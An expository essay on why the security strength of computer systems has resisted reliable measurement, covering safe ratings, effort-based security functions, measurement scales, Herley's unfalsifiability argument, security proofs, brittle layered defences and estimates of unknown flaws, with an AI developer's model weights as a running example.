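# Why security strength has resisted reliable quantification

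## What a measure of security strength would have to tell us

A computer system's security strength is its ability to resist attack. Governments and researchers have tried to grade that ability since the 1980s. The US Defense Department's "Orange Book" of 1985 sorted systems into levels of trust, and an international scheme, the Common Criteria, came later. In *Directions in Security Metrics Research*, a survey for the US standards agency NIST, Jansen (2009) judged that each major effort had met with only limited success. There is still no accepted way to state security strength as a number.

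Other trades have such measures. Bellovin (2006), in *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics*, gives the example of a wooden-framed wall. A wall with studs, insulation and plasterboard of a certain specification is rated to resist fire for one hour, and deeper studs and thicker insulation raise the rating to two hours. Bellovin wanted an equivalent for software but reluctantly concluded that nobody could supply one without a major change in technology, because a single bug can break a whole layer of defence at once.

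A safe is a closer comparison than a wall, since burglars, unlike fires, choose their tools. The American testing organisation UL (2009) sorts burglary-resistant safes into classes such as TL-15, for which testers attack the door and front face with tools for 15 minutes, and TRTL-60X6, for which they attack the door and body with tools and torches for 60 minutes. Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, explains that even the best ratings look short because testers work in a laboratory with good equipment, which favours the attacker. Some US government containers have a forced-entry rating of zero minutes, but a burglar in the field might still need an hour or longer to open one.

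Even these ratings guarantee less than they seem to. A burglar with a better drill could open a thirty-minute safe sooner, while most burglars work in worse conditions than the testers and may need longer. Blaze therefore treats the ratings as guidelines, useful mainly for comparing one safe with another. Still, the buyer of a safe knows what sort of attack the testers made, with what tools and for how long, whereas the buyer of a server has no comparable information.

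### Why "how secure is it?" has no answer

In *Security cannot be measured*, Meneely asks which is more secure: Windows, Mac OS X or the White House. Intruders have got into all three. The question sounds silly because the three serve such different purposes, but the same problem arises with a single system.

Suppose an AI developer stores its newest model's weights in a file. Weights are the learned parameters of a model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The file is probably very secure against a curious employee with no access rights and a free afternoon, but it would be rash to assume the same against a foreign intelligence service with five years to spend and money for bribes. Security also depends on the attacker's goal, since backup copies make the weights harder to destroy but easier to steal. It also matters whether the attack can be detected. Blaze distinguishes forced entry,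 which leaves obvious evidence, from covert entry, which only an expert inspection might reveal, and surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace. The developer may never learn that its weights were stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Security strength is how well a system resists a stated attacker pursuing a stated goal over a stated period. It can't be measured until someone specifies the system, attacker, goal and period. Defining the system takes care. If an engineer who can read the file could be bribed, the system includes that engineer as well as the server.

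Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They borrowed from reliability engineering, where the basic quantity is the time until a device next fails. Time works badly for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They put effort in its place: money, hours, skill and whatever else the attacker spends, including work done beforehand on somebody else's machine. Let *E* be the effort needed for the next breach, which nobody knows in advance. The security function is then

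*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*),

the probability that an attack of effort *e* is not enough. It falls as *e* grows. Littlewood and colleagues did not settle how to add a month of labour to a bribe, and they called their proposal tentative. Still, it makes one consequence easy to see. Suppose (the figures are invented) that developer A's defences would resist a small team working for a month with probability 0.99 and a large team working for two years with probability 0.2, while developer B's figures are 0.9 and 0.5. A is stronger against the small team and B against the large one. Asking which developer is more secure, full stop, gets no answer, and better data would not supply one.

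### Four claims about one file

People often say "secure" when they mean one of four different things. About the weights file, the developer might claim:

- *Strength:* a criminal group of ten skilled people, working from outside for a year, would fail to copy the file nine times in ten.
- *Risk:* there is a 3% chance that anyone copies the file in the coming year, and the loss would come to about $500 million.
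- *Compliance:* the file sits on encrypted storage, two people must approve any access, and every other control on the required list is in place.
- *Assurance:* an outside team with full documentation spent six weeks trying to copy the file and failed.

Strength concerns whether an attempted attack would succeed. Risk also depends on who attacks, how often, and how much harm a successful attack would do. Littlewood and colleagues separate the two by treating breaches as a function of attacker effort, and effort as a process that unfolds over time. They regard strength as the more natural property of the system itself, since it does not average over the attackers the system happens to face.

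The risk of theft can change substantially while the strength of the defences stays the same. Suppose the developer faces at most one serious attack a year. There is a 50% chance of an attack by a small team, which succeeds one time in ten, and a 5% chance of an attack by a large team, which succeeds seven times in ten. The yearly chance of theft is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 8.5%. If the model becomes famous and the chance of an attack by a large team rises to 20%, the chance of theft rises to 19%, even though the defences haven't changed. A year without a theft is therefore poor evidence of strength, since perhaps nobody tried.

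Compliance is much the easiest of the four to establish, which may be why it is so often used in place of the others. Littlewood and colleagues complained that the Orange Book levels reflected how extensive a system's safeguards were, and that a higher level did not guarantee better resistance in use. NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) similarly separates implementation measures, such as the percentage of systems with up-to-date patches, from effectiveness measures, which concern whether controls achieve their purpose. A developer could require two approvals for every access to the weights, but this control would provide almost no security if the approvers clicked "yes" without looking.

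Assurance concerns the quality of the evidence, and it can vary independently of everything else. A strong system that no outsider has examined has low assurance. If the outside team had taken the file on its second day, the developer would have excellent evidence that the system was weak. Jansen notes that evaluators mostly reason about a design under simplifying assumptions and seldom measure the hardware and software directly. A favourable evaluation may therefore rest on assumptions that fail in daily operation, for instance that the system communicates only with machines under the same management.

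### What kind of number?

The conclusions we can draw from a figure for the strength of the developer's defences depend on the kind of scale behind it. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the standard classification, which sorts scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

An ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, gives only an order. Any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well, so the scale can rank one system above another but not show how much stronger it is. Security levels are nearly always ordinal, as is the five-step grading of attackers that the research organisation RAND uses for model weights. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees.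 If anyone had an interval scale of security, they could say whether this year's upgrade added as much as last year's. "Twice as strong" makes sense only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Money, elapsed time and counts are measured on ratio scales.

Forgetting this leads to mistakes in ordinary arithmetic. Suppose one developer has two sites at levels 1 and 3, and another has two sites at level 2. Both average 2, so they look equal. But the labels are arbitrary, and level 3, the top level, could just as correctly be called 10. The first developer would then average 5.5 and look far better, even though its sites hadn't changed.

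Not everybody accepts Stevens's scheme, but the objections to it don't make level 4 twice as strong as level 2. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its users ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. Stevens himself admitted that averaging ranks is often fruitful. Writers also define "measurement" differently. Stevens applied the word to any consistent rule for assigning numerals, whereas Schroeder and colleagues reserve it for interval and ratio scales and call an ordinal scale a ranking.

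A ratio scale does not remove every ambiguity either. If the average cost of a successful theft rises from $1 million to $2 million, the system is twice as expensive to rob. But if the probability of resisting a given attack rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the chance of theft halves while the chance of resisting rises by only about 6%. The same improvement can accurately be described as large or small, so a useful metric has to state which quantity doubles when its value doubles.

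### When a metric deserves trust

A security metric is a rule for assigning a system a number or rank that is meant to track its security. To be reliable, a metric must be valid, repeatable and, if it yields probabilities, calibrated.

A metric is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which can be shown by checking it against outcomes. Safe locks show how a precise number can mislead. Blaze reports that the UL standard for the most common class of American safe lock requires at least 1,000,000 combinations. The same standard lets the dial be so imprecise that neighbouring numbers work equally well, and the last number usually cannot come from part of the dial. One manufacturer also advises owners to avoid combinations that do not look random. For the loosest lock the standard allows, an owner who follows that advice chooses among 22,330 combinations. The official figure correctly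 counts combinations of marks on the dial, but it is about 45 times too high as a guide to how many a thief would have to try.

A measurement is repeatable if doing it again gives the same answer. Jansen asks for this both when the same evaluators repeat the measurement and when different competent evaluators make it independently, though he calls only the second case "reproducible". Penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, are sometimes not repeatable because the result depends on the attacker's talent and experience. If one team copies the weights in three days and another gives up after six weeks, the results reflect the teams' abilities as well as the file's security. A checklist is much more repeatable. Two inspectors will agree that the storage is encrypted, but their agreement doesn't show whether encryption would stop the thief.

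Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an assessor gives each of many systems a 10% chance of a breach within the year, about one in ten should suffer one. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a system's owner could judge how well it is holding up during a security test, then compare that judgement with a full record of the breaches, including those that went unnoticed at the time. An owner who was too optimistic should make later judgements less optimistic, provided the test resembles the real threat.

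Besides being calibrated, a measure of security strength has to distinguish the developers at greater risk from the rest. If two developers in a hundred had their weights stolen each year, an assessor could give every developer a 2% chance and be perfectly calibrated without knowing which two were in danger.

### What depends on the answer

*Why Measuring Security Is Hard* (Pfleeger and Cunningham, 2010) gives the usual reasons for wanting to measure security: accountability, proof of compliance, and finding out whether money spent on it has made systems more secure, and by how much. A ranking cannot show by how much. Suppose a control costs a developer $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance that a file is stolen from 4% to 2%. On expected loss alone, the control pays for itself if a theft would cost more than $250 million. Someone who knows only that the control raises the file's security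 from "medium" to "high" cannot make this calculation.

Regulators face the same problem. They can order a developer to install listed controls and send an inspector to look for them. Ordering the developer to keep out a well-funded criminal group would be closer to what the public wants, but regulators would then need a way to tell whether the developer had done it. Without a measure of strength, such a rule is likely to revert to a list of controls.

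Comparing developers is harder still. Jansen doubts that organisations can be meaningfully compared in general, because they hold different assets, face different threats and tolerate different amounts of risk. AI developers guarding model weights may be easier to compare, since they protect the same kind of asset from many of the same thieves. Even so, a ranking would be meaningful only if it assessed every developer against the same attacker, with the same goal, over the same period.

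Five obstacles make it hard to produce a number that could serve these uses. Claims that a system is secure are hard to test. Nobody can count the flaws that defenders have not yet found. Attackers study a defence and choose their methods to suit it. Threats change, so records of past attacks can be a poor guide to future ones. Intrusions by states are too rare and too well hidden for anyone to calculate how often they occur.

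## Whether claims about security can be tested

Stealing the developer's weights file would prove that it was not secure, but no comparable test could prove that it is. A file that has sat untouched for ten years could still be copied by a thief tomorrow. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argued that this asymmetry undermines much of the advice that security experts give, because no possible observation could show the advice to be wrong. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, took his standard from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is unscientific if no conceivable event could refute it.

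### Why nobody can refute "you need this"

The argument runs as follows:

1. A system is secure if no bad outcome, such as a theft, will happen to it.
2. People recognise a bad outcome when it happens.
3. One bad outcome therefore shows that a system is insecure. But no period without one shows that a system is secure, since the bad outcome may still be to come.
4. To refute the claim that some measure is necessary for security, a sceptic has to produce a system that is secure without it.
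5. By step 3, the sceptic can never show that any system is secure. So no observation can refute the claim.

If a bank tells its customers that a secure password needs at least eight characters, including digits and symbols, a simpler password that is secure would be a counterexample. Herley offers a candidate, a six-character lowercase password that he used at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. The bank can reply that nobody has guessed it yet, and could still say so after fifty years, or if a million such passwords had gone unguessed.

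Claims that a measure is enough, by contrast, can be proved wrong. If the bank said that random passwords of more than 40 characters are safe from guessing, a single successful guess would disprove the claim. A newly discovered attack can therefore justify adding a measure to the list of requirements, but no later event can justify removing one.

The list can grow until nobody could follow it. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a breach at one site from spreading to the others, and security advice often turns this into a requirement. For someone with 100 accounts and passwords of 40 random bits each, Herley reports, meeting it means memorising 4,525 random bits, which is like learning the first 1,362 digits of pi. (The passwords themselves account for 4,000 bits, and the rest record which password belongs to which account.)

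To prove its requirement instead of testing it, the bank would have to assume something just as strong. It could define a secure password as one that withstands a hundred trillion guesses. Six lowercase letters would then fail, because they allow only about 309 million combinations. But this would not show whether customers with short passwords lose more money. To conclude that they do, the bank would have to assume that thieves can get its password file and will work through the combinations. Because the assumption that they will do so has no date attached, it is as untestable as the original claim.

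The weak point is step 1, which takes "secure" to mean safe forever. Herley thinks that a definition with no reference to the future would defeat the purpose, and he is probably right, but a claim can refer to a limited part of the future. If the bank had said that thieves guess every six-letter password within ten years, Herley's own account would refute it. He accepts this, since his result covers only claims with no stated time interval. Defining security strength as resistance over a stated period avoids the problem.

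Adding a time limit makes only some security claims testable, because hardly anyone believes that thieves will guess every short password within ten years. Most security advice rests on the more modest claim that a measure makes harm less likely.

### When equal outcomes settle nothing

The obvious way to test the claim that changing passwords regularly improves security is to compare people who do it with people who don't. If those who change their passwords suffer less fraud, the claim is right, and if they suffer more, the advice does harm. If both groups suffer about the same amount, the result is harder to interpret, because the advice's supporters can offer three reasonable excuses, which Herley sets out.

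A security measure may show no benefit because it is a backup. Passengers on ships with lifeboats fare no better than passengers on ships without them unless the ship sinks. Attackers may also be using another route. Hiding the keyboard from people looking over your shoulder makes no difference while thieves find it easier to guess passwords or record keystrokes, but it might matter if those routes closed. Or the attack may be rare. If one user in a million falls victim each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to detect any benefit.

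All three excuses are sometimes true, and lifeboats do save lives, so nobody ever has to abandon the claim when outcomes are equal. Herley concludes that the claim is unfalsifiable. He adds that people who justify measures this way cannot rank them. They cannot say, for example, whether writing a password down is worse than leaving it unchanged for years. With no measured effects to compare, experts rely on whichever assumptions seem most plausible to them. He cites a survey by Ion and colleagues in which 231 security experts differed greatly on the importance of common recommendations.

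This seems to go a little too far. Equal outcomes can't show that a measure is useless, but they can show that its benefit to the people studied, over that period, was smaller than some amount. In an invented example, a bank randomly splits 200,000 customers into two equal groups, makes one group change passwords every month, and finds about 1,000 frauds in each group after a year. Monthly changes evidently did not halve fraud. They might still help against some future kind of attack, but the bank now knows enough to decide whether they are worth requiring today. The excuse that an attack is rare also differs from the others, since a large enough study would remove it.

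Another way to justify removing a measure from the list is to test the reasoning behind it. For regular password changes to lock out a thief who knows the old password, the thief must be unable to work out the new one. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, a review published the year after Herley's paper, Herley and van Oorschot cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who found that many new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. The experiment did not refute the claim that regular changes improve security, but it removed much of the reason for believing it.

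### A testable claim about model weights

Herley's solution is to state in advance the conditions under which a measure must make a visible difference. Lifeboats, for example, must make a difference when a ship sinks. If passengers on sinking ships drown at the same rate with or without lifeboats, lifeboats don't work, and calm voyages can't explain the result.

The condition has to be precise enough for both sides to recognise when it holds. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because whenever a measure appears to make no difference, its supporters can say the attackers were not motivated enough.

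Now suppose the developer says, "Two-person approval is essential to keeping our weights secure." As it stands, no event could refute this. Here is one way to rewrite it:

> Over the next six weeks, twenty outside teams, each holding one engineer's stolen login, will try to copy a decoy file from replicas of our network. Ten replicas will require two-person approval for access to the file and ten will not. A team's chance of success is at most 20% if approval is required and at least 80% if it is not.

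The developer can also state beforehand which results would count against its claim. It would withdraw the claim if five or more of the ten teams facing the control copied the file, because a success rate of 20% would produce that many successes only about 3% of the time. Five or fewer successes among the teams not facing the control would count equally against the claim, since the file would be harder to steal without the control than the developer supposed.

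The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original. It leaves open whether a real thief will ever steal a login, or would bribe the second approver instead. To make claims about those attacks, a developer has to test them too, and one who has tested only the stolen login should not call the control "essential".

Step 2 of Herley's argument is also a bigger problem here than with bank accounts, because the developer may never notice a theft. Herley admits that if people can't recognise bad outcomes, all claims about outcomes become unfalsifiable. That would include the developer's claim that its existing defences are sufficient, a kind of claim that is normally testable but here could be false for years without the developer noticing. Hired teams avoid this problem because they report their successes.

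Even with hired teams, refuting a claim about security takes far less work than supporting it. The developer claimed earlier that ten skilled criminals with a year to work would fail nine times in ten. If two of the first three teams succeeded, few people would still believe this, because such a result would have a probability below 3% if the claim were true. To have 95% confidence that the success rate is below 10%, the developer would need 29 teams in a row to fail, assuming that their attempts are independent, which comes to 290 person-years of attempted burglary. A claim of 99 failures in 100 would need 299 teams.

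Even a few failed attacks can be evidence of strength, depending on who makes them. Herley and van Oorschot borrow the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, meaning one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. If a team has broken into nine of the last ten companies it tried, its failure to break into the next is better evidence of strength than a failure by a team with no record. It still falls well short of showing that the company is secure.

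### Proof as a way round testing

Mathematics might be able to show that a system is secure even if observation can't. Researchers were arguing about this well before Herley's paper, partly because the US Defense Department was frustrated that it was hard to tell whether a change to a network made it more or less secure, let alone by how much. The department asked JASON, a panel of scientists that advises it, whether cybersecurity could become a science.

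JASON's *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010) argued that security metrics are statistical summaries of what people have observed, so they cannot account for kinds of attack that nobody has yet seen. An engineer can check a system against every attack on record, but the panel called that "at best a backward-looking approach". It concluded that nobody can "definitively measure a level of security" for information systems in general operation. Herley and van Oorschot quote this conclusion without its restriction to general operation, which makes it sound more sweeping than it was. JASON thought many narrower metrics could be useful, such as those behind software that detects intrusions. It also wanted researchers to make their experiments repeatable by describing the starting conditions, the permitted threats and the security goals, which is similar to Herley's repair.

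In *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity*, Schneider (2011) held that a secure system must withstand all possible attacks, including those its defenders don't know about. Since defenders usually prepare only for the attacks they know, he wanted engineers to build systems whose security follows from first principles. He admitted, however, that "we know little about those principles". He thought cryptography came close to the science he wanted.

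The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk had already gone further than Schneider. In a 2007 letter, which Herley and van Oorschot quote, he wrote that no measurement or simulation can show that attacks on a cryptographic scheme are infeasible, and that "the only way to do so" is to reason about the scheme in a formal mathematical model.

A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break the scheme could, with little extra work, also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard. If the problem is hard, no attack allowed by the proof's model can succeed without a great deal of computation, including attacks nobody has thought of. Testing can't provide this assurance, because the next attack could work even after a million have failed.

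Herley and van Oorschot reply that the proof is about a mathematical object, and no theorem can establish that the real machine under attack behaves like that object. Someone still has to find that out. They agree with Krawczyk that observation can never show an attack to be infeasible, but they say that proof can't show it for real systems either. Krawczyk was writing about cryptographic schemes, so the objection applies most strongly to people who extend his point to whole systems.

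A security proof can miss attacks that work on real programs, as happened with SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers had proved a variant of SSH secure, and then Albrecht, Paterson and Watson found an attack on SSH. The model used in the proof left out the different ways in which real programs report errors. An attacker could send small pieces of encrypted text, watch how the receiving computer reacted, and learn a little about the hidden message each time. In another case, Brumley and Boneh recovered a web server's private key across a local network by measuring how long the server took to respond.

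Sometimes a security proof guarantees nothing useful, even within its own model. Koblitz and Menezes, two mathematicians who have criticised the field, examined what proofs guarantee at the key sizes that some cryptographers recommend for practical use. In an extreme case, the proof showed only that an attack would take a non-negative amount of time.

Proofs are still useful. Herley and van Oorschot say that a proof concentrates doubt on its assumptions, so an engineer has fewer things to worry about. Their example is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a way for two parties to agree on a secret key over a public line. Its security depends on a few well-understood assumptions. When reports suggested that the US National Security Agency had found a way round it, Adrian and colleagues could use those assumptions to work out where the weakness in actual systems probably lay.

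Experience can correct some security assumptions more easily than others. If cryptographers wrongly assume that attackers cannot solve some problem, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. But Herley points out that nothing will ever reveal a mistaken assumption that attackers can steal a password file, so everyone will go on using protection they don't need.

A proof about the encryption of the weights file would help, but most of the concern would remain, because the developer's servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, somebody controls the keys, and an engineer might take a bribe. The proof also would not measure the strength of the whole system, since it would show only that certain attacks fail if certain assumptions hold. To turn this into a probability, someone would have to estimate how likely the assumptions are to hold, which again requires evidence about real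 machines and people.

### Whether security is a special case

Claims about security may be hard to test because of the nature of the subject. Dan Geer, one of the judges of the National Security Agency's prize for work on the science of security, thinks that cybersecurity may differ from everything else because it has "sentient opponents". Attackers can adapt to better defences, unlike the storms that bridge-builders have to cope with. JASON also saw no "laws of nature" like those of physics, chemistry or biology in cybersecurity, whose whole environment is artificial. But in *Fred Schneider on Building a Body of Cybersecurity Laws*, Schneider (2016) was still discussing how to build a set of laws that designers of secure systems could use.

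Herley and van Oorschot think security researchers should still say what evidence would prove them wrong, even though their field faces adaptive adversaries and lacks neat laws. Living things also face adversaries that adapt, such as pathogens, and biologists manage with few laws. Few sciences have equations as neat as those of physics. Herley and van Oorschot add that unscientific fields often excuse themselves by claiming to be unique.

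Their best evidence is a mistake that had nothing to do with clever opponents. In the late 1970s Morris and Thompson recommended that passwords include capital letters, digits and symbols, on the assumption that users would then choose something close to a random string. Organisations everywhere adopted the rule, but for three decades hardly anyone checked the assumption, although anyone with access to enough passwords could have done so in 1985. One reason was that sites stored passwords in scrambled form, which made them hard to study. When researchers did test it, they found that the rule did not have the predicted effect, because users preferred simple passwords and were good at getting round the rule.

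Still, the comparison with pathogens is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can study a defence and plan around it, which a bacterium can't do. Researchers can test a claim about the defence despite this, but the attacker's ability to adapt may limit how long the result remains true.

Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, agree that security is not special but object to the standard that Herley and van Oorschot apply. In their view, Popper's test suits universal laws expressed as logical statements, and philosophers of science have largely abandoned the idea that science consists of such laws. Biologists and sociologists more often look for mechanisms. They identify the parts of something, work out how the parts interact, and change one to see what happens. Controlled experiments help but are not essential, since astronomers study supernovas without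 being able to experiment on them. On this account, security research is already a science, and its problems differ from those of other sciences in degree and detail.

They also give an example of a security measure tested under more than one set of conditions. Egelman and colleagues, Herley among them, studied a meter that shows users how strong a new password is. In the laboratory, people chose better passwords when they saw the meter, but in a field experiment with low-value accounts, it had no discernible effect. Whether the meter helps therefore seems to depend on the setting, and stating the conditions of a claim can make this clear. The study measured the strength of the passwords but did not show whether thieves broke into fewer accounts.

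Spring and colleagues also point out that nobody observes the melting point of lead directly. People infer that lead melts at 327°C from many thermometer readings, each with its own errors. So the fact that nobody can observe security directly doesn't show that nobody can measure it. But security measurements are harder to repeat. A metallurgist can melt another piece of lead whenever she likes, and it will behave much like the last piece. The developer would struggle to find 29 comparable teams of burglars, and its network would probably have changed before they finished.

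The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Herley and van Oorschot acknowledge that a failed prediction rarely refutes a claim conclusively, because some other assumption may be wrong. If a hired team copied the decoy file, for example, the developer could blame a difference between the replica and the real network. Spring and colleagues endorse many of Herley and van Oorschot's recommendations, including the advice to make claims explicit, though they accuse the pair of reaching them through outdated reasoning. Both sides would prefer the rewritten claim about two-person approval to the original.

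Spring and colleagues probably have the better argument about whether security is a science, but their case doesn't produce a measure of strength, and they concede that conclusions in cybersecurity research are often fragile or dependent on context. Drawing on earlier work by Illari and Spring, they say general knowledge is hard to build because software changes easily, opponents are active, and defenders have good reasons to keep secrets from one another. Secrecy is a particular problem for a developer guarding model weights. Publishing exactly how a hired team got in may help a thief, but without those details outsiders have to take the developer's word for the result.

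## Unknown vulnerabilities and defences that fail all at once

When a hired team fails to copy the developer's weights file, there may have been no way in, or the team may have missed one. An unknown vulnerability is an exploitable flaw that the defender does not know about. Security researchers call it a zero-day if the program's maker doesn't know about it either and so hasn't written a fix. A defence may stop every attacker for years and then fail completely once someone finds such a flaw. Bellovin called this property brittleness.

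### Why extra layers add so little

Designers usually compensate for a weak defence by putting another behind it. Bellovin objected that an attacker can defeat the layers one at a time. More than thirty years earlier, Karger and Schell had pointed out that an attacker might buy a copy of a system and probe each layer in private.

A lock with three dials of ten positions each may take 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tries to open if the thief gets no hint until all three dials are right. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, 30 tries are enough. Layers of software usually behave like the dials that click. Three layers that each take 10 units of effort to break take 30 in total, rather than the 1,000 the defender might have hoped for, and a fourth adds only another 10.

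Bellovin wanted layers of defence whose difficulties multiply, but said that nobody knew how to build them. One idea was to shuffle where a program keeps its data in memory, so that an attacker has to guess. But the attacker might bypass the shuffling, for example by slipping database commands into a web form. Another idea was to have each layer detect intrusions and repair itself, so that the attacker would have to keep breaking the outer layers. The repair would have to finish before the attacker got through the next layer, and research on this was at a very early stage in 2006.

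The sum of 30 shows that layered systems are weak, but they can still be measurable. If each layer really adds 10, then 30 is a good measurement. Brittleness makes measurement difficult because the effort needed to break a layer depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Suppose a layer takes one day to break for an attacker who knows of a flaw and 100 days for one who has to find one. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is about 50 days, which is far from the time either attack takes.

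Even so, this layer has a security function of the kind that Littlewood and colleagues proposed. Its chance of resisting attack falls to 50% after one day of effort, stays there until day 100, and then falls to zero. Bellovin accepted that engineers might estimate the probability that a program is vulnerable, for instance from the effort spent on auditing it, but he denied that this would measure the program's strength. If strength is a probability of resisting a stated attacker, such an estimate is closer to a measure of strength than he suggested, though it is hard to find out whether a figure like the 50% is right.

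Layers do help when an attacker has only a limited chance of breaking each one, but much less if they share a weakness. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now add a 5% chance that one flaw defeats all three. The chance of a complete breach becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 5.1%, which is roughly fifty times higher. A fourth layer with the same weakness would only bring this down to 5.0%. Testing the layers separately would not reveal the problem. Each would fail 14.5% of the time, and an assessor who multiplied the three results would report a risk of 0.3%.

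Such a flaw can exist in a computer chip. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes Zenbleed, a bug in one generation of AMD processors. Anyone who could run a certain sequence of instructions could read sensitive data from anywhere on the same machine, even from inside a sandbox or a container, two ways of isolating programs from one another. Both defences failed together because both relied on the chip. The developer's login system, approval software and encrypted storage may likewise share an operating system or an administrator. Almost all of the risk in the calculation above comes from the 5%, the figure for which the developer would have the least evidence.

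### Counting flaws without finding them

In 2011 Bellovin and two colleagues described the bugs that remain in a program as an obstacle to any security metric, because most security holes come from buggy code and they knew of no way to measure how many bugs are left. Engineers have traditionally estimated this number by plotting reported errors over time and extending the curve. This is reasonable if people find bugs more or less at random, but attackers search for them, so the number they find depends on how hard they try. A year with few reports might mean that a program has few bugs left, or that the people who hunt for them were looking elsewhere.

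The three then argued that an accurate metric would make defence unnecessary. They reasoned that anyone able to measure the security of a large program would have to be able to identify every vulnerability in it, and the owner could then repair the program until the metric reached zero.

The argument omits the possibility of estimating how many flaws there are without finding each one, as ecologists estimate fish populations without catching every fish. Suppose two reviewers search the same program separately. One finds 20 flaws and the other finds 25, of which 10 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found, so she probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 50. Together they have found 35, which leaves about 15 in unknown locations.

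This estimate assumes that the reviewers search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, some flaws are obvious and both reviewers will spot them, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too small.

The 2011 argument does work against a perfect metric. If a meter showed the exact number of flaws in any piece of code, the owner could find every flaw by measuring each half of the program, then each quarter, and so on. An estimate of 50 flaws, give or take 15, could not be used this way, because removing one flaw would not noticeably change it.

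Systems would still need defending even if every flaw were known, because somebody would have to fix the flaws. According to *SoK*, a preprint on AI and vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports of flaws in other people's software directly to the maintainers. By November 2026 the maintainers had fixed 165 of them, or 5%. Even after a fix exists, it can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines in large organisations.

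Researchers often use a much cruder estimate, the length of the program. Jain, Tsai and Porter (2017), in *A Clairvoyant Approach to Evaluating Software (In)Security*, found 384 papers from leading computer science conferences that used lines of code to judge security, against 31 that offered a formal or mathematical proof. They also compared length with the number of publicly reported vulnerabilities in 164 open-source applications. Programs with ten times as much code tended to have about two and a half times as many reported vulnerabilities, but length explained only a quarter of the variation, even on a logarithmic scale. They concluded that length is not useful for comparing two programs of roughly similar size.

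Their data also show a deeper problem, which is that the number of reported flaws does not measure how many exist. Böhme remarks that a system's known flaws might reflect its importance more than its insecurity, because people search harder where the rewards are greater. An obscure program may have no reported flaws just because nobody has examined it.

### Why flaws have to be presumed

Böhme argues that we should assume exploitable flaws exist in any sufficiently large software system. He gives nine reasons, in three groups.

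- *Deciding what counts as secure.* Engineers may not know every property that a secure system needs, and even when they know one, they may fail to define it precisely enough to check.
- *Reasoning about the system.* Engineers reason about a model, whose assumptions may be false and which leaves out detail. Testing covers only some of the things a program can do. There are also mathematical limits, since no general procedure can answer every question about how programs behave.
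- *People and institutions.* Everyone relies on compilers, chips and colleagues that they have not checked. Customers want speed and low prices, which often conflict with security. And flaws can stay hidden for as long as nobody has a reason to look for them.

His best example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. It has about 8,700 lines of code, and its makers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof to verify it. In 2013 Murray and colleagues gave the first proof that a kernel of this kind enforced a policy on where information could flow, so that a program without permission to read a secret could not read it.

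About four years later, an attack called Spectre broke this guarantee. To save time, a modern processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts work before the prediction can be checked. If the prediction is wrong, the processor throws the result away, but the abandoned work slightly changes how long later operations take. When the branch depends on a secret, an attacker can work out the secret by carefully timing those operations.

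The proof covered the program's behaviour in a model that left out the processor's timing, so Spectre did not expose a faulty step in it. The researchers now know that seL4 also has to be "constant-time", meaning that its running time must not depend on secrets. But this property is hard to define precisely. A rule against guessing at branches that depend on secrets would deal with Spectre, but a related attack, Meltdown, requires another rule about the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. Later processors may leak secrets in ways that neither rule covers.

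Spectre also exposes a limit of the two-reviewer method. If two reviewers had examined seL4 in 2014, they might have agreed on every flaw and concluded that none remained. Neither would have listed the timing leak, because neither would have thought of it as a flaw. The overlap between reviewers' findings can help to estimate how many flaws of a familiar kind they have missed, but it can't account for kinds that nobody has recognised.

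Böhme's nine reasons don't quite establish his conclusion. They explain why nobody can guarantee that a large program is free of flaws, but the claim that it probably contains some rests on experience, which is ample. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024, for example, Manfred Paul alone broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. But if every large system has flaws, knowing this doesn't help anyone choose between two of them. Böhme still ranks seL4 among the most secure systems ever built, despite Spectre.

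He recommends treating each successful attack as a counterexample. Engineers should fix the program, work out why their methods missed the flaw, improve the methods, and look for the next flaw. One way to find counterexamples is a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Böhme says the size of an unclaimed bounty is a kind of economic guarantee of the system's security.

Such a guarantee would be in dollars and not require anyone to find a flaw. But it assumes that anyone who finds one will sell it to the company. Böhme reports that two brokers were paying $2.5–3 million for a complete method of breaking into a phone and keeping access, and that a third had offered $20 million. If a phone maker's $1 million bounty goes unclaimed, people may have found flaws and sold them to brokers for more.

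### Estimates of what a search has missed

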